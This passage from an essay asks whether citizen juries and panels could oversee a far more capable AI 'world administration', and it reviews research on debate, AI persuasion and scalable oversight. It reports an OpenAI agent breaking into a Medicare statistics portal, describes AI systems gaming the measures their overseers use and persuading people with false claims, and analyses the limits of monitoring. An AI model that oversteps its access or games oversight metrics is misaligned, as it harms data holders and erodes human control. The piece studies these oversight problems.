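A parliament of 500 members would need about 25,000 jurors at any one time. That would be expensive, but it would also be expensive for lobbyists to win over so many people who served so briefly. As in Bagg's scheme, the jurors would not write laws. They would judge their representative's conduct in parliament by criteria they chose themselves. One example in the article is the British Liberal Democrats, who promised in 2010 to oppose any rise in university fees and voted six months later to nearly triple them. Jurors could have decided whether the reasons for breaking the promise were good enough.

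Politicians are unlikely to welcome scrutiny by citizen panels. In 2006 Ségolène Royal, who was seeking the French Socialist nomination for president, proposed that citizens' juries regularly question elected representatives. One opponent asked whether she wanted people's courts in the style of Pol Pot or Mao. She withdrew the idea within a week, although polling found 59 per cent of the public in favour.

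The administration would have no constituencies, but each river basin could have a standing jury. Jurors from the four countries would question the administration every month and, if dissatisfied, could trigger a vote among all the basin's adults on replacing the person or system managing the water. Such a jury might notice a gradual decline in the coastal wells that no single decision would have brought before one of Bagg's juries.

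### The case for letting panels write the rules

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would go much further and replace elected legislatures. He thinks most voters know too little about politics to tell whether their representatives are doing a good job, which leaves representatives free to serve the wealthy and powerful. In his proposed system, lottocracy, people drawn by lot would each make laws on one subject.

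In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, Guerrero (2021) imagined thirty single-issue legislatures, each with 300 members serving three-year terms, a third of whom would be replaced every year. Twice a year, each legislature would choose its agenda, hear from experts and campaigners, consult the public, and then draft and vote on laws. His 2024 book changes the design to twenty legislatures of 450 members each. *Lottocracy*, a critical review of the book in Boston Review, gives water quality and access as one possible subject. A legislature for that subject could write the law on shared rivers itself.

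Guerrero answers several of Bagg's worries. Members would spend three years on one subject, which would give them time to learn it. Experts would have to disclose who funds and employs them, and organisers could draw the speakers at random from a list compiled by their profession. An industry would then have to win over a whole academic field to be sure of a friendly expert. In the book, veterans of earlier panels oversee the choice of speakers instead of permanent staff. Two bodies could merge when their work overlapped, as those on water and farming often would, and further assemblies could handle the budget. But the members of a budget assembly would have to compare water with medicine, schools and everything else, the kind of broad task that Bagg thinks takes years to learn.

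The agenda may be harder to protect than the choice of experts. Boston Review points out that well-funded interests would have the most time and money to submit proposals, and that an industry facing stricter rules could overwhelm the water legislature with distractions. Greene (2026), in another review of *Lottocracy*, objects that a system without elections leaves no role for organised opposition. People who wanted a change of direction would have no party to back and nobody to vote out. Under a world administration, they would also have no other government to turn to.

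The case for binding power is stronger. Guerrero told UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast* (2023) that climate assemblies had made strong recommendations which elected officials then ignored. Landemore gave a more basic reason for wider powers when she told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that people were reaching the limits of choosing only their rulers and not the outcomes. She favours a single assembly, drawn by lot, that legislates on everything. This would keep facilitators from dividing up the subjects out of sight, but it would also give novices the broadest possible job.

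Some supporters of sortition complain that Bagg's juries leave the powerful in charge. In *Bagg* (2022), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, the contributor Yoram objects that elites would set the juries' rules, agenda and information. He adds in the comments that weak uses of sortition have existed for decades without attracting much public interest. Bagg replied there that he wants ordinary people to have as much independent power as possible, and that people with a limited task can better keep their independence. He was also open to broader oversight, such as an annual jury on whether to remove a chief executive. A comment on *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) objects that Guerrero, whose legislatures would have far more power than Bagg's juries, also does not trust the members to run their own affairs.

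Bagg can answer that in a democracy, an elected legislature, which voters can replace, writes the laws that his juries apply. A world administration might have no such legislature. If the administration wrote both the rule on shared rivers and the water plan, a jury's finding that the plan followed the rule would be a very weak check on the administration. Somebody else has to write at least the most important rules, and this is the best argument for giving some of that work to a panel.

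### Four tasks on one river

A panel could do this without taking over all law-making. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks that people often lump together as governing AI: stating values, diagnosing technical incidents, choosing an emergency response and reviewing conduct afterwards. The essay is about AI policy in general and relies more on reasoning than evidence, but the division also works for the administration.

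**Stating values** suits a citizens' assembly because it involves deciding what people care about and what risks they will accept, and there is usually time to think. For the river, the assembly might be asked, "When a shared river cannot supply everyone, how much of its irrigation water may one country have to give up so that people in another have safe drinking water?" Suppose it answers that a country may lose up to a fifth of its irrigation water, and only if those people can't otherwise get drinking water at reasonable cost.

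Bagg's objection still applies here, since whoever briefs the assembly could influence the answer. It might help if the four countries submitted competing rules and the assembly chose one. Bagg suggests that panels could help set the political agenda by judging a series of concrete proposals from outside groups. He thinks this is the best way to understand Ireland's successful citizens' assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion.

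**Diagnosing an incident** does not suit a panel. Suppose that one March much less water reaches the coast than the administration promised. Engineers have to find out whether a faulty gauge, illegal pumping or an error in the rainfall model caused the shortfall. They need specialised knowledge and have to work fast. Xiyue adds that sharing the technical details with an assembly could be risky, for instance if they showed how to fool the gauges. A panel could still ask later whether the administration had investigated promptly.

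**Choosing an emergency response** is also too urgent for a panel. If a dam in the headwaters starts to crack, the administration can open the gates and flood farmland in one of the middle countries, or wait and risk losing a city downstream. It has a few hours to decide, and 500 people would need longer than that to arrange a meeting. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set limits on emergency action in advance. It would decide whether the administration may flood a country's farmland without its government's consent to save a city, and if so, on what conditions and for how long. The assembly might allow three days of flooding if independent engineers confirm the danger and residents get a warning.

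Apart from speed, setting the limits beforehand prevents the administration from deciding for itself what counts as an emergency and escaping its ordinary rules whenever they become inconvenient. It also means a jury doesn't have to invent a standard after the flood, when knowing the outcome might lead it to condemn a sensible decision that ended badly or excuse a reckless one that ended well. But nobody can foresee every emergency. If the dam needed four days of flooding, the administration would have to break the three-day limit or close the gates early. The assembly could reduce that risk by letting a second body extend the limit, which would also stop the power from continuing by default.

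**Reviewing conduct** suits an oversight jury. After the flood, it could decide whether the administration had warned residents before opening the gates. Xiyue has in mind reviews of what institutions have already done, but a jury could also examine the water plan before it took effect. Under the assembly's rule, it would decide whether the country at the mouth of the river could get safe drinking water another way at reasonable cost. The upstream country's advocate might argue for a desalination plant, and the advocate for the plan might reply that the plant would double water bills. If the jurors thought the plant was affordable, they would send the plan back.

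Checking whether the administration followed a rule is a narrow task, but it can still require judgment. An auditor could calculate faster than a panel whether a plan takes more than a fifth of the upstream country's irrigation water. A panel is more useful when a rule contains a word like "reasonable", because no measurement can settle whether the administration acted reasonably.

### When the standard is vague

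Some standards leave almost everything to judgment. If the founding document said only that the administration must act in humanity's interest, a jury would have to decide whether the water plan served that interest. To answer yes or no, the jurors would have to weigh harvests upstream against wells at the coast, estimate the effect on food prices, consider people not yet born and compare the plan with every realistic alternative. They would have nearly as much to learn as legislators, and whoever prepared them could steer them almost as easily.

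The river panel introduced at the start has much the same problem. Its 500 members vote on the whole plan without a stated standard, so they are more like the second chamber that Bagg doubts than the juries he favours.

Bagg accepts that people will always disagree about the public interest, and that jurors will have to decide partly for themselves what it means. But he argues that they can often recognise a violation of it without knowing the best outcome. For example, experts may disagree about how a government should auction broadcasting rights, but everyone can see that a telecoms company shouldn't bribe the auctioneer.

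The example is less helpful than it looks, because a simple rule against bribery would produce the same verdict without mentioning the public interest. A jury could more easily decide whether a plan clearly violated humanity's interest than whether it served that interest, and it would reject a plan that left a city without drinking water. But reasonable people could defend or oppose the actual water plan, so the jury would probably let it through, along with almost any other plan that was not outrageous.

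The burden of proof would then decide many cases. The upstream farmers would nearly always lose if they had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the plan harmed humanity. If the administration instead had to prove that the plan was good for humanity, it would often lose, and the river would stay divided as it was. Whoever set the burden of proof would in effect be choosing between the farmers and the people at the coast.

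A vague standard does less damage when the verdict is not final. Constituency jurors can use whatever criteria they like partly because voters make the final decision on a recall. A jury applying "humanity's interest" could likewise be allowed to send a plan back with its reasons but not overturn it. If juries kept raising the same complaint, a citizens' assembly could turn it into a rule, and later juries could overturn plans that broke it. For the river, "humanity's interest" might eventually include a limit on how much water a country can lose, a minimum supply of drinking water and a duty to consider cheaper alternatives.

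## Can ordinary people judge a system more capable than they are?

A jury deciding whether a desalination plant is affordable needs to know what the plant would cost. The administration's estimate would come from models that no juror could rebuild. Giving the jurors one narrow question reduces their work but does not help them spot a mistake in the figures.

### What oversight takes for granted

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Nobody needed to state the assumption because it had always held. John Rawls thought that those in power must be able to justify how they use it with reasons open to every citizen. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only when nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, so they must be able to contest what officials do. Joseph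 Raz asked for less, arguing that an authority can be legitimate even if its subjects do not understand its reasoning, as long as following it helps them do what they already have reason to do. But they still have to be able to tell whether it helps.

Rost tests the assumption on an imaginary AI authority that is far better than any human institution at most of the work of government. Its mandate is limited, its powers lapse unless human institutions renew them, and those institutions can also suspend or dissolve it. It also tries to do its job. Even so, Rost finds that it fails four of his six tests. Citizens could not follow its justifications or effectively contest its power. Its mandate would keep growing because it would outperform everybody else at each new task, and there would be nothing to fall back on if this single authority broke down. He thinks better institutions might solve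 the last two problems, while the first two need political theory that nobody has written yet. His remaining tests, accountability and corrigibility, depend more on technical progress. Rost excludes a world government, so an automated world administration would be a harder case than his.

Rost also warns that checks which look separate may all depend on the same ability. A central bank publishes its reasoning, its governor answers legislators' questions, and politicians can eventually replace the governor. If the published reasoning is obscure, legislators with economists on their staff can still see whether inflation met the target. In the river case, the administration might publish its model, answer the panel's questions and withdraw the plan if it lost the vote. But 500 people who can't evaluate the model also can't tell a good answer from an evasive one. Their vote would be close to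 a guess, and adding another hearing or vote would not help much.

Rost anticipates the complaint that an AI authority was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. It is harder to answer the narrower complaint that the usual checks fail partly by definition, since he calls a capability gap radical once overseers can no longer evaluate a system well enough for those checks to work. The definition leaves open which of the administration's decisions are beyond a panel's ability to evaluate. A panel could probably still evaluate a proposal to move flood sirens to higher ground, however capable the system that drew it up.

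It also matters why people cannot follow a decision. Rost calls a system opaque if people lack the tools to inspect its reasoning or its owner keeps that reasoning secret. His example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it in sentencing, with warnings, although the developer treated its workings as a trade secret. COMPAS is a simple statistical model that anyone with some training could understand if the company published it. Reasoning is incomprehensible, by contrast, if no human could follow it even with a complete record. A judge's 200-page opinion is difficult, but a diligent reader can follow it because judge and reader think in similar ways.

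Research may reveal how a system reasons, but it can't make that reasoning simple enough for people to follow. Rost expects that people usually won't be able to follow it, because a system limited to reasoning they understand would lose the advantage that led them to put it in charge. This conclusion seems hasty, since finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. The administration might search through millions of possible water plans in ways no human could follow and still defend its choice with reasons anyone can check, such as that the plan keeps the salt in every town's wells below a certain level. Other features of the plan may have no short defence. The upstream country might have to give up 18 per cent of its irrigation water rather than 15 because of thousands of small interactions that no summary captures.

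### Judging by results

People often judge experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Patients, for instance, notice whether a treatment works. A panel could similarly ask whether coastal wells got fresher after a water plan and whether upstream farmers lost more than the administration had predicted.

Keeping score this way gets harder as the system grows more capable. Rost raises two difficulties. The first is that the authority changes the world by which people judge it. If harvests hold up, the cause may be the plan or just the rain, and there is no second river without a plan for comparison. Central banks raise the same difficulty, and people still manage to evaluate them. The second difficulty is more troubling, because the system can anticipate the measures and shape them. If the panel judges water quality by salt levels at twelve test wells, a system that works towards that target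 may protect those wells better than the hundreds that nobody tests, even if it has no intention to cheat. The panel could test different wells each year, but salt might still be the wrong thing to measure, and the administration may be the only party that knows enough about the water to tell.

Rost suggests confining such an authority to areas where people can assess outcomes. But a worldwide administration would also have to handle matters such as migration and climate, whose outcomes appear decades later. A jury that reviews a river plan before it takes effect has no results to assess, only the record of earlier plans for other rivers.

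Jurors can still test some claims directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies how a person might verify an AI model's claims without seeing how the model reached them. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If the administration claimed that the aquifer under the coast was nearly dry, for example, the jurors could pick a spot at random and have a crew drill there, even if they did not understand the administration's groundwater model.

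Repeating a check makes a false claim less likely to pass. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a check misses a false claim one time in five and the jury bungles the check one time in ten. A false claim then passes one check at most three times in ten. If each check is equally reliable whatever the earlier results, it passes four less than one time in a hundred. But a true claim must also pass all four, and if every bungled check counts against it, it will fail about one time in three. Real checks may also go wrong for the same reason each time, such as a faulty drill, and then repeating them adds little. Many claims about the distant future can't be checked by drilling anywhere.

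Some of a panel's decisions, such as how many lost harvests a safe well is worth, are value judgments rather than calculations. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer a right to be in charge from superior knowledge. This is the strongest reason for involving ordinary people, but they still need accurate facts. If a panel accepts a plan believing that one harvest in ten will be lost, and the real figure is one in four, it has approved a much greater loss than it intended.

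### What 500 people might notice

Landemore argues, in Rost's summary, that a group of people who think differently and deliberate together can outperform individual experts, however capable those experts are. This argument for panels does not depend on values. It requires that the members make different mistakes, so that one person notices what another has missed, and that the group recognises a better answer once somebody offers it.

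The river panel would probably make more varied mistakes than a committee of hydrologists. A farmer from the headwaters might know that half the canals on the administration's map silted up years ago, and a nurse from another continent might ask what happens to clinics when the taps run dry. But the panel would find it harder to recognise the better answer. If a fisherman says that the plan ignores the value of seasonal floods and the administration answers with forty pages of modelling, the other 499 may not be able to tell who is right. Rost adds that Landemore's argument concerns people, who share the same kind of mind, and does not settle whether a diverse group keeps its advantage over something that thinks in an entirely different way.

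The value of what panelists know may also shrink. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had beaten both the chatbot and people working alone. They concluded that the people had probably supplied knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that diminishes as models improve. Knowing that a local canal has silted up may stay useful longer than knowing a textbook fact, because perhaps nobody has written it down, but a worldwide administration would have satellites that might detect the silt.

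### Two AI advocates and a lay judge

The panel might not have to find the administration's mistakes itself if an equally capable system pointed them out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a procedure called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, because a system defending a false claim has to keep its whole story consistent, while its opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can see. In the river case, one system might claim that desalination would double water bills. The other might reply that this estimate uses an outdated electricity price, and the two could keep arguing until they reached something the jurors could look up, such as a signed contract for a similar plant.

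Irving and colleagues meant the judge's verdicts mainly as feedback for training AI systems, but the judge is in much the same position as a panel. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in 2019 on how non-experts could get correct and helpful answers from experts.

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Another 2024 study found that when the debaters lacked that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer the question directly. Hiding a text from the judge only roughly simulates a gap in capability,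 because it gives the debaters more information without making them better at reasoning.

Later experiments looked at people who start out with the wrong idea. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of the model GPT-4o debated, arguing for opposite verdicts over three rounds and citing sources, and the judge could question both. In the others, a single copy argued for a verdict chosen at random, which researchers call consultancy. Over 448 sessions of each format, the share of correct judgments rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Consultancy did most harm when the model argued for the wrong verdict and the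 judge had begun with the right one, which judges kept in only 49 per cent of such sessions.

Carro and colleagues used newer debaters and gave them no hidden text. They collected judgments from 507 people on scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and roughly half began with a false belief about their subject. In the basic debate format, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

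The 16-point gain is good evidence that hearing both sides can correct a mistaken belief. The final score is less impressive, since the judges were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten and random guessing would have been right half the time. The questions were also much simpler than a water plan, because they depended on specialised facts and not on long chains of reasoning. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having experts verify them. They also assigned each debater a position to defend, so the results show how people cope with ordinary arguments for a false claim, not with the most misleading case a capable system could find.

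The same experiment offers some support for using a group. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into majority votes by small groups, accuracy after the debate reached 62.5 per cent, or 65.3 per cent if confident members' votes counted for more. In a separate condition, groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 per cent before the discussion to 62.2 per cent after it. Combining votes, which lets different people's mistakes offset each other, seems to have helped more than discussion. The result does little to refute Landemore, because a citizens' assembly deliberates over several weekends rather than a few minutes. But it is a reason to have panelists record a private vote before they talk.

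Replacing the people with AI judges would not be a safe shortcut. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate made some models more accurate and others less accurate. Discussion helped panels of seven judges when they came from several models and had different personas, but not when they were copies of one model. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority were more likely to give way when they were right than when they were wrong.

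Recchia and colleagues tested people in a position closer to that of a jury that already knows which plan the administration prefers. They gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of an invented language, and let them question an AI model that they knew to be right most of the time. Participants got 55 per cent of answers right on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model. The model alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did no clearly better or worse overall, but they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. An oversight jury might therefore welcome such arguments, since its purpose is to catch the occasional bad plan.

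All these systems are far weaker than the administration would be. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who compared oversight methods in four games, including the party game Mafia. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. A 16-point gain with today's models may therefore not carry over to a system that can do a ministry's yearly work in an afternoon.

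Debate also needs a capable opponent. If the administration runs all the strongest systems, the upstream country would have to use a weaker one to argue its case or borrow one from the administration. A borrowed copy might argue sincerely and still miss any mistake that comes from the design it shares with the administration's system. Catching one side in an error also doesn't prove the other side right. The administration may have the price of electricity wrong and still be correct that the plant is too expensive.

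### When the administration argues its own case

The upstream country might have only human advocates, which could make the hearing uneven. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, typically for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system.

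The AI systems moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. They also beat a group of elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and practised beforehand. Most of the debaters returned for two days of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity their firm had raised money for over several years. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

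The AI's advantage seems to come largely from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up.

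The administration ought to be able to persuade the panel to accept a sound plan, but it might do nearly as well with an unsound one. The Athenians limited speeches with a water clock, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a similar rule would help here. Perhaps it could cap the length of submissions and the number of factual claims, and allow time to check each claim before the next hearing. Even then, the upstream country would need advocates as good as championship debaters to be as persuasive as the administration.

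The experiments may exaggerate the danger for a panel. People chatted alone with one persuader and heard nobody argue the other side, whereas panelists would hear opponents, question witnesses and have weeks to think. The AI's lead was also smaller among better informed people, but still 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among the less informed. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's influence on people who answered a follow-up survey had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That drop would not help much if the panel votes on the last day of the hearings. The panel could vote again later, but the follow-up does not show how much of the effect wears off in the first few weeks.

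### People who already check algorithms

Governments have been asking people to check automated decisions for years. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require such checks and found evidence that people are unable to perform the oversight expected of them. Green and Kak (2021) point out in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* that institutions adopt algorithms to make up for human deficiencies, but then ask humans to supervise them. Oversight can also fail because overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Green notes in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

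Later evidence mostly supports his pessimism. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, mainly when making decisions. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person usually made the result worse. The average disadvantage disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so it may not be inherent to such teams. But in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people who researched an AI system's answers online grew more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

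Algorithms do not always outperform people. Rost cites research in which COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. The administration would be different, because the difficulty in judging it is that it would be more capable than the people checking it.

An official who approves hundreds of automated decisions a week is in a much worse position to judge them than a jury with one case, several weeks and advocates on both sides. Green's findings are therefore a stronger argument against sending panels the administration's routine decisions than against sending them the water plan. But juries would still face the problem of the weaker partner. Suppose 98 of every 100 plans are sound, and panels reject six in ten of the bad ones and one in ten of the sound ones. They would stop about one bad plan and ten good ones, so roughly nine vetoes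 in ten would be mistakes. That could be worthwhile if the bad plan would have left a city without water and the good ones were only delayed by a few months. The high share of mistakes is another reason to let juries send a plan back with questions instead of rejecting it.

### Would elected or expert overseers do better?

A parliament would face much the same difficulty. Rost's examples of working oversight all depend on someone who can evaluate the experts' work, whether legislators with economists on their staff, national specialists who examine European rules, or courts that decide whether an official has exceeded his powers. A representative has more time to learn than a panelist and can hire advisers, but those advisers could not redo the administration's work. Unlike panelists, representatives also have careers to protect.

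Specialists would do better on some questions. A hydrologist who reads the administration's data might notice that a rain gauge has reported the same figure for three months, which few jurors would think to look for. But specialists are struggling to measure even today's systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026, METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models were by then reaching that level. This is a limit of the test and does not prove that the models are beyond understanding. METR could raise the limit by adding longer tasks, but skilled people would have to design and work through them, which would take more of their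 time with each extension.

For the river, it would be sensible to have independent specialists inspect the data and the model and report in public, including where they disagree. Suppose they conclude that the desalination plant would probably be affordable but has a one-in-five chance of a ruinous overrun. Hydrologists and engineers are no better qualified than anyone else to decide whether people on the coast should take that risk so that the farmers upstream can keep their water.

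## What can a panel find out if the administration supplies its information?

The independent specialists who inspect the river model would still depend on rainfall and salt readings that the administration had collected. The administration would also write the forecasts and might supply the AI assistants that explain them to the panel. A reading could be missing from the records, a forecast could rest on a bad assumption, or an assistant could leave out an important doubt. In each case, the briefing would still seem clear and plausible to the 500 members.

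This problem is separate from the capability gap, because even 500 brilliant hydrologists could not spot a dry well that appears in no record. It can also arise without dishonesty, since an administration that is trying to do its job will still pass on mistakes it has not noticed.

### Too much information, or too little

A party to a decision can gain control over it by overwhelming everyone else with information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this information capture and uses the US Environmental Protection Agency's pollution rules as her main example. Well-funded groups send the agency a stream of letters, technical comments and petitions, all of which it must by law consider. Groups with less money or expertise can't keep up and drop out, so the well-funded groups can win without persuading them, and few people are left to challenge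 the claims that remain. Wagner adds that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and nobody is trying to manipulate them. An agency can also gain control over its own decisions by overwhelming the public with information.

The administration could do this to the river panel just by being open. If it published every run of its model, the upstream country's advocates might need years to find an outdated electricity price. Wagner blames "filter failure" rather than openness itself. By this she means that the rules never require anyone to cut their material down to what readers need. The panel could impose a filter by making the administration list the dozen claims the water plan depends on, with the evidence for each.

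But whoever applies the filter decides what to leave out. Frijters, in *Would sortition help against corruption?*, imagines a citizens' jury that votes yes or no on policies parliament has already passed. The background papers would run to tens of thousands of pages, so he thinks whoever gave the jurors a short version would effectively control them. Jurors could look for information themselves, but he expects them to trust the officials anyway, because the state that produced a law has most of the expertise on it. Bagg uses "information capture" in a looser sense that fits this kind of dependence, applying it to regulators' reliance on industry. In that sense, an administration could capture a panel with a two-page briefing as easily as with a flood of documents.

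Stutzer and Frey defend their trustees by pointing out that elected politicians also depend on better-informed officials. They add that citizens need to grasp only the fundamental issues, and that experts can supply the rest. Citizens also bring their own information about what an organisation can and can't do, which Stutzer and Frey consider less distorted than reports from officials with something to gain.

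The comparison with parliaments is fair, but it is less reassuring about the administration. Politicians who doubt their officials can turn to a university, a newspaper or another country's ministry, where people keep separate records and know how to analyse them. A worldwide administration might leave no foreign ministry with its own figures. Citizens could still report what they notice, such as the taste of salt in their water on the coast, but few of the 500 panel members would live there. The panel would have to call witnesses from the river basin.

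### Why a bigger panel would not help

Part of the appeal of a large panel comes from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right. If every member is more likely than not to choose the right answer, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty. Suppose 101 jurors must decide whether the desalination plant is affordable, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The chance that a majority is right is about 98 per cent.

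Now suppose all 101 read the same briefing. Seven times in ten it is sound, and each member has the same 60 per cent chance as before. Three times in ten it is misleading, and each member's chance falls to 40 per cent. After a misleading briefing, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time, because a large group magnifies a tendency to be wrong just as it magnifies a tendency to be right. The overall chance of a correct verdict is:

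0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 2% ≈ 69%

Adding members barely changes this. With 501 members, the figure is just under 70 per cent, and no panel, however large, could exceed 70 per cent, because the briefing would still mislead every member three times in ten.

In this example, each member is right 54 per cent of the time on average. If 501 such people made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 96 per cent of the time, so the members' low individual accuracy is not the main problem. Better briefings would help more than a bigger panel. If only one briefing in ten were misleading, the original 101 members would reach the right verdict about 88 per cent of the time.

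These numbers are invented, and real panelists would not all follow a briefing so closely. A farmer who has repaired irrigation canals, for example, has her own reasons to doubt a leakage figure. The theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, so it is of little use in deciding how much risk people at the coast should bear. But it shows why 500 votes are weak evidence for a factual claim if all 500 voters got their information from the same source.

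### Opening files at random

A panel could inspect the administration's decisions directly instead of relying on the briefing. Suppose the administration grants permits to pump groundwater and must refuse any that would dry up a neighbour's well. If one permit in 1,000 breaks this rule, a random sample of 3,000 files has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one breach. Divided among the panel's 500 members, that is only six files each.

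Members also have to recognise a breach when they see it. If they spot only one breach in five, the effective rate falls to one in 5,000 files, and the chance of finding a breach in 3,000 files drops to about 45 per cent. To get back to 95 per cent, the panel would have to read about 15,000 files, or 30 per member.

Members are more likely to catch a breach if they each read different files than if several read the same one. If three members read each of the 3,000 files and overlooked breaches independently, the chance of catching at least one would rise to about 77 per cent. If they used the same 9,000 readings on 9,000 different files, it would rise to about 83 per cent. Readers may also overlook the same breaches, which would make rereading less useful. If a file describes a dry well in routine language, the second and third readers may miss it for the same reason as the first.

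Rare breaches are much harder to find. If one decision in a million were a breach, the panel would need to read about 3 million files for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, even if members recognised every breach they saw. That is 6,000 files per member, or more than a year and a half of full-time work at half an hour per file. Yet an administration that made a billion decisions a year would commit 1,000 such breaches annually.

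Random inspection is better at finding common faults, such as careless permits, than a single secret order to divert a river. A panel could reduce this weakness by examining every decision above a certain size and sampling the rest. It would also need a complete list of decisions, and the administration would have to deposit the files elsewhere before the draw so that it could not alter the selected ones. The Athenians similarly drew their jurors on the morning of the trial, so that nobody could bribe them beforehand.

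Even an unaltered file contains only what the administration wrote in it. If the administration recorded that the neighbour's well is full, somebody has to look in the well to check. An AI assistant could read 3 million files quickly, but the panel would depend on it to notice what mattered. OpenAI has recently used its own models for a search of this kind.

### A breach that only OpenAI knew about

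Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff did not see the email until the next afternoon.

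OpenAI thus took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to report even partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach only while reviewing past incidents, after news that its agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face.

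A legal duty to report could shorten the second delay. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. But a deadline does not help if nobody has noticed the breach, and more than half of the delay in the Medicare case may have come before OpenAI noticed anything.

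Human institutions can be just as slow. The Australian prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches at Services Australia. In 117 of them, the agency took 50 days or more after learning of the breach to tell the country's information commissioner.

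OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and Services Australia could compare this account with its own logs. A panel would have no separate record to compare if one administration ran the portal, the agent and the logs. The panel could hardly repeat OpenAI's search either. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing some 50 petabytes of data using its models and about 7,000 specialised processors.

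### An index rated by the systems it measures

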